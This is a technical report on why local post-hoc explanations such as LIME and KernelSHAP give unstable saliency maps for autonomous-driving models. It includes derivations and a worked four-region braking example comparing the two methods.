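# Instability of local post-hoc explanations for perception and driving models

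## What a local explanation of a driving model is, and what makes it unstable

A local post-hoc explanation is an account of one output of a trained model, produced afterwards without changing the model. For a car that drives by camera, it is usually the street image with colour over the parts that contributed most to a braking decision, a planned path or the detection of a pedestrian. LIME and KernelSHAP, two widely used methods, make such pictures by altering the image many times and fitting a simple model to the resulting outputs. The coloured parts can change even when nothing of interest has changed, such as when the method is run a second time, run on the next camera frame, or run by a colleague who divides the image differently.

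The perception and driving models in this report are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers until the outputs fit many examples. No engineer writes the resulting rule, and nobody can simply read it off the numbers, so people call these models opaque and try to explain them from outside.

### What the models put out

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the classical self-driving system as a sequence of modules: perception finds and classifies objects and marks the drivable area, prediction forecasts where other road users will go, planning generates a trajectory, and control turns that trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands.

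Camera-based perception models differ in how finely they describe the scene. A classifier gives one class and a probability for the whole image, such as "stop sign, 0.97". An object detector gives a box for each object it finds, with the box's coordinates, a class and a confidence. A segmentation model labels every pixel as road, car, sky and so on. *Noise-Free Explanation for Driving Action Prediction* (2024) uses BDD-100K, a public collection of street photographs that measure 720 by 1280 pixels, so a full segmentation of one photograph has 921,600 labels.

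A driving model outputs something the car can act on, most simply a named action. *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) introduced BDD-OIA, a set of busy street scenes with labels for four actions: move forward, stop or slow down, turn left, and turn right. The labels mark what the car could do rather than what a driver did, so one frame may allow both moving forward and slowing down.

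Other models output a steering value. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) trained a network to map pixels from a single front-facing camera directly to steering commands. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers* (2017) defines the command as 1/r, where r is the turning radius, so it is zero on a straight road and grows as the bend tightens.

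A third possibility is a trajectory, the path the car should follow over the next few seconds. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) presents such a model from Nvidia. The model first generates a short text that links the driving decision to its causes, and then a series of acceleration and curvature values that a further step converts into a trajectory. Networks that map sensor input directly to an action or a planned trajectory are called end-to-end driving models, although *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that many of them keep recognisable intermediate parts.

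The usual explanation methods explain a single number, such as a class probability or a steering value. To explain a trajectory, someone must first reduce it to one number, such as the speed after two seconds or the sideways distance from the lane centre. This choice can change the explanation, because a cyclist who matters for the speed may not matter for the sideways distance.

With end-to-end models, it is also often unclear whether an explanation concerns perception, reasoning or decision, as Zablocki, Ben-Younes and colleagues (2021) point out in their review, *Explainability of deep vision-based autonomous driving systems*. If the coloured picture leaves a pedestrian uncoloured, the network may have failed to detect the pedestrian, or it may have detected the pedestrian without this affecting the steering.

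### Explaining afterwards, one image at a time

The alternative to a post-hoc explanation is a built-in one. A small decision tree is a list of yes-or-no questions that a person can follow from input to output, so the model serves as its own explanation. Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, call such methods ante-hoc and consider them generally more trustworthy, but note that building them takes a lot of expert knowledge. Post-hoc methods don't change the model, so they don't reduce its accuracy. But according to Zablocki and colleagues, post-hoc explanations may be persuasive without being accurate, whereas a transparent system's explanations are faithful by design.

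Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour as a whole, while a local one covers its output for a single input, such as the decision to brake at a particular frame. Kuznietsov and colleagues add an intermediate scope, the cohort, which covers a group of inputs. Local explanations are attractive in driving because people tend to ask about particular events, but an explanation of one frame may not hold for the next.

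Most local explanations of image models are saliency maps, pictures that highlight the influential parts of the input. The colours represent attributions, each of which is a number that measures how much one part of the input contributed to the output. Zablocki and colleagues sort the methods that produce attributions into three families.

Back-propagation methods need access to the network's internals. They start at the output and pass information back through the layers, typically to compute the gradient, which is the rate at which the output would change if a pixel, or a value in some intermediate layer, changed very slightly. Examples include Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, and VisualBackprop, an early method for driving networks that is fast enough to run in the car.

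Perturbation methods only need to run the model. They cover, grey out or blur part of the image and record how much the output changes. If the probability of "brake" falls from 0.9 to 0.2 when a grey patch covers the cyclist, the method assigns the cyclist a large attribution.

Local approximation methods build a simpler model, called a local surrogate, that imitates the opaque model near the image being explained. The surrogate is usually linear, meaning that it is a weighted sum with one weight per region of the image. A region is a group of pixels that the method switches on or off together, and the weights are the explanation. LIME works this way, and the review describes SHAP, the family that includes KernelSHAP, as a generalisation of LIME.

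Perturbation and local approximation methods overlap. LIME and plain occlusion both cover up parts of the image, but occlusion measures a patch's importance directly from the change in output when it is covered, while LIME fits one surrogate model to the outputs for many versions of the image with several parts covered at once. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, accordingly use only two categories and count LIME as a perturbation method. In driving scenes, the covered region can also be a whole object, such as a car or a traffic light, which makes the result easier to interpret.

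### Four reasons for a different answer

Suppose an engineer uses a saliency map to explain why a driving model braked, and the map highlights a cyclist at the left edge of the frame. The next day, the map for what seems to be the same case highlights the zebra crossing instead. This change could have four quite different causes.

The first source of instability is chance inside the explainer. With 50 regions there are 2^50 combinations of covered regions, about a million billion, so LIME tries only a random sample of them, and another sample gives a somewhat different surrogate. This variation comes from the explainer, since neither the model nor the image has changed. *S-LIME* (2021), a paper on stabilising the method, concludes that such differences between reruns put the usefulness of the explanation in question. Sampling stability is the agreement between explanations of the same input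 from runs with different random seeds (a seed is the starting number that fixes a computer's sequence of random draws). *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) recommends fixing the seed or sampling deterministically. This makes the explanation repeatable but doesn't ensure that the sample is a good one. If an engineer always uses seed 42, other seeds would still give explanations that differ just as much. Plain gradient methods don't have this problem because they contain no random step.

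The image may also have changed a little. Two consecutive frames look alike to a person but differ in thousands of pixel values. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that similar inputs should get similar explanations, because an explanation meant to hold around a point should stay roughly constant near it. This property is input stability. When it fails, it is harder to tell whether the model or the explainer is responsible. A sensible first check is the model's output. If the probability of braking fell from 0.9 to 0.3 between the frames, the model itself is sensitive to the change, and a different explanation is expected. If the output barely changed, the explainer is a more likely cause, but the model may still be responsible, since it can give the same output while relying on the cyclist in one frame and the brake lights of the car ahead in the next.

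The third possibility is that the analyst made different choices. Before running LIME or KernelSHAP, the analyst decides how to divide the image into regions and whether to fill a switched-off region with its mean colour, black, a blur or generated background. Filling a cyclist's region with its mean colour leaves a cyclist-shaped blob on the road, which a network might still treat as an obstacle, while filling it with generated asphalt leaves an empty lane. The two resulting explanations can differ and both be correct, because they measure the effects of different changes to the image.

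*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about tabular data, such as loan applications. SHAP methods estimate Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is its average marginal contribution over all orders in which features can be added. To compute it, the method has to fill in the absent features. Filling them in differently changes the value being estimated, so more samples cannot make the two answers agree. The explainer's settings cause this change, not the model, and the fault lies with an analyst who doesn't report them.

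Finally, the model may have changed, or its output may be random. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes Alpamayo as producing its driving commands by starting from random noise and refining it in steps, so two runs on the same frame can produce different trajectories. If an explainer queries such a model a thousand times, its measurements mix this random variation with the effects of covering regions. Fixing the random seed removes the variation, and *VLADriveBench* (2026) does this to check that Alpamayo reproduces its trajectory exactly. However, the explanation then applies to only one of the many random draws the model could have made.

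Explanations can also change when manufacturers retrain their models. Training is partly random, so two equally accurate networks may base the same decision on different evidence. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) proves that two networks can assign the same label to every input and still have arbitrarily different gradients almost everywhere. This result applies most directly to back-propagation methods, which use gradients. In all these cases the instability comes from the model, and two different explanations may both be correct. However, *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) cautions that differences between two models' attributions are not conclusive evidence that the models work by different mechanisms.

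In practice these causes occur together. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) observe in *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of LIME and its variants, that someone given an unstable explanation cannot tell which part of the process made it unstable. The remedy is to vary one thing at a time. Hwang and colleagues use separate seeds for the model's training and for the explainer, so they can change either one while holding the other fixed.

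### Stable and worthless

The explanation that changes least is not necessarily the best. A method that highlights the centre of every image, whatever the model, produces the same explanation on every rerun, on every neighbouring frame and after every retraining, but it is worthless because its output does not depend on the model.

What it lacks is fidelity. For a surrogate, fidelity means how closely its outputs match the opaque model's outputs near the input. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, give both properties exact definitions. Write f for the model, x for the image and Φ(f, x) for the list of attributions. Their measure of instability, max-sensitivity, is the largest change in the explanation over all inputs y within a small distance r of x:

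max ‖Φ(f, y) − Φ(f, x)‖, over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

For fidelity they alter the image substantially, by an amount I, and compare the change in output that the attributions imply with the change that occurs. The average squared gap is the infidelity:

E[(I·Φ(f, x) − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

The centre-highlighting method gets the best possible score, 0, on the first measure because its explanation never changes. It gives the region containing the cyclist at the left edge an attribution of 0, which implies that removing the region would not change the output. If removing it lowers the braking probability from 0.9 to 0.2, the squared gap for this alteration is 0.7², or 0.49, which is a large error for a probability.

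Researchers disagree about whether making an explanation more stable must make it less faithful to the model. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) argues that no explanation can maximise all four of the desirable properties it considers, which include faithfulness and robustness, unless the model is linear. Yeh and colleagues prove that averaging an explanation over nearby inputs can, under certain conditions, lower both sensitivity and infidelity. These results are compatible. Smoothing a noisy explanation can at first make it both more stable and more faithful. Once those gains run out, the two goals conflict, and further smoothing pushes the explanation towards one that is the same for every input.

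A surrogate can match a network's outputs on a thousand altered images, and so have high fidelity in this sense, without resembling anything that happens inside the network. Zablocki and colleagues use "fidelity" more strictly, to mean an accurate depiction of the internal process that led to the decision.

### Who relies on the answer

Engineers use explanations to find faults. If an explanation shows that a model brakes for shadows, they may collect more images with shadows and retrain. But if the shadow was highlighted only because of random sampling, they can spend weeks on a problem that doesn't exist while the real fault remains. Engineers should not want every fluctuation smoothed away, though. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that someone who is debugging may reasonably want an exact trace from output to input, including background noise. If a model's reliance on a cyclist changes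 from frame to frame, the engineer needs to see that change.

For safety assessors, and for courts and insurers after a crash, an explanation is evidence, so it has to hold up when a second expert examines it. Kuznietsov and colleagues say regulators want transparency for auditing and certification. Two experts who run the same method on the same recorded frame, but with different seeds or replacements, could blame the collision on different objects, each with a map to support the claim. An assessor therefore needs the settings and the spread of results over repeated runs as well as the map.

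Passengers are the least able to detect an unstable explanation, because they see one map briefly and cannot rerun the method. The map is there mostly to build trust, and Zablocki and colleagues ask for special care that maps shown to car users reflect the model's true behaviour. A steady, plausible highlight on the road ahead would reassure most people, even when the model was responding to something else.

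## How LIME and KernelSHAP fit a simple model around one image

LIME and KernelSHAP fit a weighted sum to a model's outputs for many partly covered copies of one image. They differ in how much each copy counts in the fit and in which outputs the sum must match exactly.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that the same code can explain a neural network or a decision tree. The paper defines the explanation of an image x as the simple model g that minimises

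L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here f is the opaque model, L measures how badly g imitates f near x, π determines what counts as near, and Ω penalises complexity. This definition leaves most of the details open, and the LIME package now sets several of them differently from the 2016 paper. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) analyses the image version with the package's default settings.

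### LIME step by step

LIME first splits the image into d regions. By default it uses quickshift, an algorithm that treats every pixel as a point with five coordinates, three for colour and two for position, and groups the pixels that cluster together. These groups, called superpixels, are patches of similar colour, such as a stretch of asphalt or the side of a white van. Garreau and Mardaoui counted an average of about 60 per image in one set of ordinary photographs. Quickshift does not identify objects, so a pedestrian in a dark coat can end up in the same region as a dark car behind them.

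LIME then makes n altered copies of the image, 1,000 by default. For each copy it tosses a fair coin for every region and records the results as a list z of ones and zeros. A one leaves the region as it is, and a zero covers it with the replacement, by default the region's own mean colour. If pixel u lies in region j, its value in the copy is

z_j · x_u + (1 − z_j) · r_u

where x_u is the original value and r_u the replacement.

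Covering several regions at once can reveal effects that covering them one at a time would miss. If a pedestrian and a red light are both in view, covering either one alone may leave the braking output unchanged, so a method that covers one region at a time would rate both as unimportant. Ribeiro and colleagues saw this problem in tests on models that classify book and film reviews. A comparison method that removed one word at a time did badly on decision trees because removing a single word often didn't change the prediction.

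With fair coins, a typical copy also has about half its regions covered. With 100 regions, about 96% of copies have between 40 and 60 covered, and a copy with fewer than ten covered almost never occurs. The 2016 paper instead drew the number of regions to keep first, with every number equally likely, and then chose which ones, so lightly covered copies came up regularly.

Both methods then run the model on every copy and record one number y_i for each, such as the probability of one class. This step takes most of the time. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed around ten minutes to explain one prediction of Google's Inception, a large image classifier.

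Copies that resemble the original should count for more, so LIME gives each one a weight. For a copy with s of its d regions covered, the weight is

π = exp(−(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / (2ν²))

where ν is the kernel width, 0.25 by default. The expression 1 − √(1 − s/d) is the cosine distance between the copy's list z and the list of all ones, which represents the original image. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two lists. The list z contains d − s ones, so the cosine is (d − s) / (√(d − s) · √d), which simplifies to √(1 − s/d).

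With the default width, a copy has weight 0.87 when a quarter of its regions are covered, 0.50 when half are covered, and 0.14 when three quarters are covered. Garreau and Mardaoui point out that the weight depends only on how many regions are covered. Covering a patch of sky therefore lowers a copy's weight as much as covering the pedestrian does, regardless of the size of the two regions or their effect on the model's output.

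LIME now fits the surrogate. It looks for the intercept β_0 and the coefficients β_1 to β_d that minimise

Σ π_i (y_i − β_0 − β_1 z_i1 − … − β_d z_id)² + λ‖β‖²

The first part is the squared gap between the model's output and the surrogate's, weighted and summed over the copies. The second part penalises large coefficients, which pulls them towards zero and makes this a ridge regression. Its weight, λ, is 1 by default. With 1,000 copies and no more than about 100 regions, the squared gaps far outweigh the penalty, so Garreau and Mardaoui set λ to zero in their analysis.

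The surrogate's coefficients are the attributions. LIME's picture usually highlights the five regions with the largest positive coefficients. According to the package documentation, LIME also computes the surrogate's intercept, its prediction for the original image, and its R², which is the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. The picture shows none of these, although they are the first things to check when judging whether to believe it.

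The effect of a kernel width of 0.25 depends on the distance measure used with it. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) analyses a version of LIME whose weight is exp(−s/ν²). For an image with 20 regions, half of them covered, that formula gives a weight of about 10^−70, while the cosine formula gives 0.50. When nearly all the weights are that small, the ridge penalty dominates the fit and pushes the coefficients towards zero, and Tan and colleagues attribute much of LIME's instability to this. Their explanation holds for the formula they study, but it doesn't carry over directly to the package's default settings, where the penalty has little influence.

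### The values that the coefficients approach

As the number of copies grows, the coefficients settle on fixed values. (How many copies this takes determines the sampling stability.) Garreau and Mardaoui derive the values exactly. The general formula combines several weighted averages of the model's output and is hard to read, but it becomes simple when the kernel width is very large, because every copy then has weight 1. The coefficient of region j is then

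β_j = 2 (E[f | z_j = 1] − E[f])

E[f] is the model's average output over all copies, and E[f | z_j = 1] is its average output over the copies in which region j is visible.

LIME sets each region's variable z_j to 0 or 1 by a separate fair coin toss, so the variables are independent. In a regression on independent variables, each slope is the variable's covariance with the output f, divided by the variable's variance. Here the variance is 1/4, and the covariance is E[z_j f] − E[z_j] E[f] = ½ E[f | z_j = 1] − ½ E[f]. Dividing the covariance by 1/4 gives the formula for the slope, 2(E[f | z_j = 1] − E[f]).

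Region j is visible in half of the copies, so E[f] lies halfway between the average of f with the region visible and the average with it covered. The coefficient is therefore the difference between those two averages. If the mean braking probability is 0.7 over copies that show the cyclist and 0.4 over copies that don't, the cyclist's attribution is 0.3.

Voting theorists call this quantity the Banzhaf value, the average change a member makes to the result when every combination of the other members is equally likely. *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) proves that Banzhaf values are the exact solution of an unweighted linear regression over all combinations. LIME with a wide kernel estimates these values.

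The formula averages over copies with about half the regions covered, which limits how local the surrogate is. The attribution describes what the cyclist contributes to the output when about half the street scene is hidden, which may differ from what it contributes in the scene the camera recorded. The default kernel width doesn't change this much when there are many regions. With 100 regions, copies with 40 covered have weight 0.67 and copies with 60 covered have weight 0.34, so nearly all the copies have weights within a factor of two of one another. Tan and colleagues similarly argue that no weighting can make an explanation local if the copies are far from the original. They treated each image as a long list of pixel values and found that on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the distance between LIME's copies and the original is typically about 0.7 times the original's length.

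### Why explanations add up

If a steering model averages the outputs of five networks, LIME's explanation of the model is the average of its explanations of the five networks. More generally, if f = f₁ + f₂, the coefficients for f are the coefficients for f₁ plus those for f₂.

The reason is that the model enters the calculation only through its outputs. LIME draws the coin tosses and computes the weights without consulting the model. Without the penalty, the best coefficients are

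β = (ZᵀWZ)⁻¹ ZᵀW y

where the rows of Z are the lists z_i, W holds the weights, and y is the list of outputs. Everything to the left of y is a fixed table of numbers. Multiplying it by y₁ + y₂ gives the same result as multiplying it by each and adding. The ridge penalty only changes the fixed table, so on a shared set of copies the property still holds exactly. If an engineer explains f₁, f₂ and their sum in three separate runs, sampling noise will make the totals differ slightly.

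This is useful for trajectories. An engineer who explains the car's sideways position at one, two and three seconds on the same copies can average the three explanations to get the explanation of the average position, without running the model again. But explanations don't combine this way across a non-linear step. Many networks add up evidence into an unbounded score and then convert the score into a probability between 0 and 1. Even if the explanation of the score is the sum of the explanations of the pieces of evidence, the explanation of the probability is not. The method also fails if the software first uses the outputs to select a few regions, as the 2016 version of LIME did, because it can then select different regions for different models.

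Garreau and Mardaoui also work out what LIME reports for a model that is itself a weighted sum of pixel values, f(x) = Σ λ_u x_u, where λ_u is the model's weight for pixel u. The coefficient of region j approaches

β_j = Σ λ_u (x_u − r_u), summed over the pixels u in region j

This is exactly the change in output when region j alone is covered, and it doesn't depend on the kernel width. If the opaque model is linear, the surrogate therefore loses only the detail inside each region. Any dependence on the kernel width comes from the model's non-linearity.

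### A braking scene by hand

For example, a street image might have four regions: a pedestrian, a red light, a parked car and a tree. The model outputs 1, for "brake", if the pedestrian or the red light is visible, and 0 otherwise. There are 2⁴ = 16 combinations of visible and covered regions, which is few enough to use all of them in the fit, with equal weights and no penalty.

The output is 0 only when the pedestrian and the red light are both covered, which happens in 4 of the 16 combinations, so the average output E[f] is 12/16, or 3/4. Whenever the pedestrian is visible the output is 1, so the pedestrian's coefficient is 2 (1 − 3/4) = 1/2. The red light has the same coefficient for the same reason. The parked car is visible in eight combinations, and six of them have output 1. Their average is also 3/4, so the car's coefficient is 2 (3/4 − 3/4) = 0. The tree's coefficient is 0 for the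 same reason.

The intercept follows from the fact that a least-squares fit gets the average output right. On average each region is half visible, so 3/4 = β_0 + ½ · ½ + ½ · ½, which gives β_0 = 1/4. The complete surrogate is

g = 1/4 + 1/2 · pedestrian + 1/2 · red light

The surrogate ranks the features correctly, with the two real causes tied for first and the two irrelevant features at zero. But for the full image, which is the one it is supposed to explain, it predicts 1/4 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.25, while the model outputs 1. If the output is a probability, it can't exceed 1.

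The linear fit is off by the same amount in every other case. With one of the two causes visible, it predicts 0.75 where the model outputs 1, and with neither visible, it predicts 0.25 where the model outputs 0. The squared error is therefore always 1/16. The variance of the model's output is 3/4 · 1/4 = 3/16, so R² is 1 − (1/16)/(3/16) = 2/3. Least squares minimizes the squared error, so no other linear fit has a higher R².

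LIME's default weights change these numbers. With ν = 0.25, all 16 combinations and still no penalty, the coefficients are about 0.31 for the pedestrian and the red light and −0.01 for the parked car and the tree. The intercept rises to 0.51, and the prediction for the full image is 1.11. The default weights favour copies with few regions covered. In most of those, at least one cause of braking is still visible, so the cases where the output drops to 0 have less influence on the fit. Narrowing the kernel can thus reduce the pedestrian's attribution from 0.50 to 0.31 even though the model, the image and the regions stay the same. The tree's small negative coefficient also comes from fitting a linear function to a nonlinear one, because the model ignores the tree.

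### KernelSHAP as the same regression with other weights

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from the same kind of surrogate, a weighted sum of on/off variables,

g(z) = φ_0 + φ_1 z_1 + … + φ_d z_d

but they first state what the attributions φ should satisfy. Local accuracy requires the surrogate to match the model's output for the image being explained. Missingness gives an attribution of zero to anything absent from that image. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a region contributes at least as much as before, whatever else is visible, its attribution must not fall. Lundberg and Lee show that only Shapley values meet all three conditions. LIME's surrogate for the braking scene fails the first, since it predicts 1.25.

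As a formula, the Shapley value of region j is

φ_j = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! · [f(S with j) − f(S)]

The sum runs over all sets S of other regions, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the regions in S come before j. If the four regions in the braking scene all start covered and are uncovered in a random order, the output jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as either the pedestrian or the red light appears. Each of these two appears before the other in half of the orders, so each has the value 1/2, and the parked car and the tree have the value 0. LIME gave the same four values with equal weights.

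For a real image with 60 regions, nobody can go through all the orders. Lundberg and Lee found that a weighted regression leads to the same values, and KernelSHAP is the method that runs this regression on a sample of combinations. A combination with k of the d regions visible has the weight

(d − 1) / (C(d, k) · k · (d − k))

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k regions out of d. There is no ridge penalty. When k is 0 or d the formula divides by zero, and the weight becomes infinite, which means that the surrogate must match the model exactly on the fully covered image and on the original. These two requirements fix the intercept, φ_0 = f(everything covered), and the total of the attributions, which has to equal f(original) − f(everything covered). In practice one uses the two equations to eliminate two unknowns and fits the rest by ordinary means.

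The braking scene confirms this. With d = 4, the weights are 1/4 for one visible region, 1/8 for two and 1/4 for three. The output for the fully covered image is 0, so φ_0 = 0 and the attributions must sum to 1. The pedestrian and the red light play the same role in the model, so let each have the attribution a. The parked car and the tree are then left with ½ − a each. Adding up the weighted squared errors over the remaining 14 combinations gives

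3 (a − ½)² + 3/8

which is smallest at a = 1/2. The result is again 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0.

The two surrogates still differ, because their intercepts do:

| Visible in the image | Combinations | Model's output | LIME, equal weights | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither pedestrian nor red light | 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| One of the two | 8 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Both | 4 | 1 | 1.25 | 1 |

KernelSHAP is exactly right for the original and the fully covered image, but its errors on the partly covered images are larger than LIME's. Its mean squared error over the 16 combinations is 1/8, twice LIME's, and its R² is only 1/3. Lundberg and Lee criticise LIME for choosing its weights by rule of thumb and so violating local accuracy or consistency. Their description is fair, but in the braking scene, enforcing local accuracy makes the overall fit worse. LIME's line is the better choice here for predicting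 the effect of covering things, while KernelSHAP's is better for attributions that must account for the whole output.

Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and that asking which of two methods is correct usually amounts to asking which conditions one prefers. Lundberg and Lee's proof is consistent with this, since it shows that Shapley values are the only option for someone who already accepts the three conditions.

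Another difference is that LIME relies mainly on copies of the image that are about half covered, while KernelSHAP relies mainly on copies that are almost complete or almost empty. With 50 regions, the combinations that show a single region have a total weight of 1 in KernelSHAP's regression, as do those that hide a single region. The combinations that show 25 regions have a total weight of only 0.08, although there are more than a hundred trillion of them.

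The agreement on 1/2 and 1/2 is also partly luck. Suppose any one of five things in the scene is enough to make the model brake: the pedestrian, the red light, a stop sign, a cyclist or the brake lights of the car ahead. The Shapley value of each is 1/5. With equal weights, LIME gives each one 2 (1 − 31/32) = 1/16, because another cause is almost always visible when LIME covers one of them. The five attributions add up to about 0.31, and the intercept rises to 0.81. The picture leaves out the intercept, so it doesn't show most of the braking decision. Attributions this small are also easily lost in sampling noise. LIME's attribution to each cause shrinks as more causes are added, even though the model's confidence in braking stays the same.

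*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 explanation methods by three choices: how the method removes a feature, which model behaviour it examines, and how it summarises each feature's influence. LIME and KernelSHAP both examine a single prediction, but LIME summarises influence with an additive fit and KernelSHAP uses Shapley values. They can also differ in how they remove features. LIME for images replaces a removed feature with one fixed substitute, while KernelSHAP in its general form fills in values from a set of background examples and averages the outputs. If the analyst gives KernelSHAP a single replacement image, this difference in removal disappears. Tan and colleagues then write the two methods as the same regression with different weights and penalties.

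According to its documentation, the SHAP software runs the model 2d + 2,048 times per explanation by default, or 2,148 times for an image with 50 regions. Since version 0.47.0, it also keeps only ten features by default, which it selects with a lasso, a regression whose penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero. At least 40 of the 50 regions therefore get an attribution of zero, whatever they contribute. The attributions still sum to the output difference, so the contributions of these regions are assigned to the remaining ten. This default departs from the theory in the 2017 paper, and using the paper's penalty-free regression requires changing it.

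### What a weighted sum loses

A second braking model outputs 1 only if the pedestrian and the red light are both visible, so it also outputs 1 for the full image. Its average output is 1/2 when the pedestrian is visible and 1/4 overall, so LIME with equal weights gives the pedestrian 2 (1/2 − 1/4) = 1/2. The red light again gets 1/2 and the other regions 0. The Shapley values are also the same, because the output now jumps when the later of the two appears, and each is later in half of the orders. R² is again 2/3.

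The two models therefore get identical explanations, but they behave differently on the road. If the light turns green while the pedestrian is still crossing, the first model brakes and the second drives on. A weighted sum gives each region a single contribution that doesn't depend on what else is visible, so it can't represent "either is enough" or "both are needed". LIME's surrogates differ only in their intercepts, which are 1/4 for the first model and −1/4 for the second, so they predict 1.25 and 0.75 for the full image. KernelSHAP's surrogates are identical, with intercepts of 0. More samples wouldn't help, because the calculation already used all 16 combinations. Covering only the red light does distinguish the models, since it leaves the first model's output at 1 and drops the second's to 0.

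Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023) write in *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* that LIME's surrogate loses non-linearity, while SHAP can detect it, depending on the model. They are right about LIME, but their claim about SHAP needs a qualification, at least for attributions of single regions. Shapley values include the joint effect of the pedestrian and the red light, but they split it evenly between the two, so nobody can recover it from the resulting numbers.

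Ribeiro and colleagues warn that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input. They suggest estimating the surrogate's faithfulness on the altered copies and showing the user that estimate. R² is a reasonably good measure of this faithfulness. A value near 1 means that a weighted sum describes the model's behaviour on the altered copies, and a value of 2/3 indicates that the sum leaves something out. R² doesn't identify what is missing, as the two braking models show.

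"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, also points out that describing an image by which regions are on or off limits what an explanation can express. A model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro" responds to the tint of the whole image, which no list of visible and hidden regions can describe. Similarly, a driving model might slow down because the whole scene is dark. LIME would then spread small coefficients over many regions, and the five it highlighted would explain very little.

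Garreau and Mardaoui provide some indirect evidence of how far real vision networks are from linear. They replaced each network with a linear approximation, built by averaging its gradients along the path from the original image to the replacement image, and calculated LIME's coefficients for that approximation with their formula for linear models. For 1,000 images per network, they compared the top five regions with the five that LIME found on the network itself. They used the Jaccard index, which is the number of regions on both lists divided by the number on at least one list. It was 0.99 for a network with one layer and 0.71 for one with twelve, both on 32-by-32-pixel images. On ordinary photographs it was 0.43 for MobileNetV2, a compact network, and 0.35 for InceptionV3, a larger one. A score of 0.35 means that two or three of the five regions were the same, while a random choice would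 score 0.05. Some of the mismatch must be sampling noise in LIME, since each run used only 1,000 copies, and the comparison doesn't show which list was better. Still, the decline suggests that a linear approximation misses much of what affects the output of networks of a realistic size.

A weighted sum can be enough when one cue dominates the decision, because combinations of cues, which the sum cannot capture, then matter little. In the best-known experiment of the 2016 paper, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so that it learned to rely on snow alone. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, only 3 trusted it and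 25 mentioned snow.

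## Why two runs on the same image can disagree

In the braking scene, the pedestrian and the red light each got a coefficient of exactly 1/2 because the fit used all 16 combinations of visible and covered regions. A normal LIME run draws its copies at random, so with 100 copies, one run might give the pedestrian 0.46 and the red light 0.53, and the next 0.52 and 0.47.

The standard error measures how far a coefficient typically lands from the value it would reach with unlimited copies. With equal weights and a fair coin for every region, its square is about

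(variance of the surrogate's errors) / (n · 1/4)

where n is the number of copies and 1/4 is the variance of a coin toss. In the braking scene the surrogate misses the model's output by 1/4 every time, so the variance of its errors is 1/16 and the standard error is 1/(2√n). That is 0.05 with 100 copies, 0.016 with 1,000 and 0.005 with 10,000. Halving the error takes four times as many copies.

The braking model contains no randomness, so all of this noise comes from the surrogate's misfit. If the model were an exact weighted sum, the surrogate would fit it without error, and every run with enough different copies and no ridge penalty would return the same coefficients. A low R² therefore suggests unstable coefficients as well as a poor fit, because a model that a weighted sum describes badly also needs more copies to produce stable coefficients.

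### Values settle, but the order may not

The pedestrian and the red light have the same true coefficient, so chance decides which one ranks first. Sampling more copies makes the estimates more accurate but doesn't make their order stable. With a million copies, the estimates might be 0.5003 and 0.4998, both correct to three decimals, and another seed would be just as likely to reverse their order.

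Using more copies can resolve near-ties, but the number needed rises quickly as the gap shrinks. Suppose two regions have true coefficients that differ by δ, with the same noise as in the braking scene. A run orders them correctly 95% of the time once the number of copies, n, reaches about 1.35/δ². That is 135 copies for a gap of 0.1, 13,500 for 0.01, and 1.35 million for 0.001. At LIME's default of 1,000 copies, only about two runs out of three correctly order regions with a gap of 0.01.

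This matters because LIME's picture shows the top five regions, however small their coefficients, and leaves out the coefficients themselves. Suppose a street image has 60 regions and only two of them, a pedestrian and a red light, affect the braking output. The other three places go to whichever of the 58 irrelevant regions got the largest positive noise. Two runs will usually agree only on the pedestrian and the red light.

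Researchers measure agreement between such lists with the Jaccard index. Eight regions appear on at least one of the two lists and two appear on both, so the index is 2/8, or 0.25, no matter how many copies LIME draws. Someone who saw only this score would call the explanation badly unstable, although both runs found both causes and put every other coefficient close to zero. Showing the coefficients next to the picture, or leaving out regions whose coefficients are within two standard errors of zero, would remove most of the disagreement.

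### What the theory guarantees

Garreau and Mardaoui prove that the values do settle. For a model whose output never exceeds M in size, there is a fixed list of coefficients that LIME approaches. The whole list from one run lies within a distance ε of it, with probability at least 1 − η, once the number of copies is of the order of

max(M, M²) · ε⁻² · d⁷ · e^(4/ν²) · log(8d/η)

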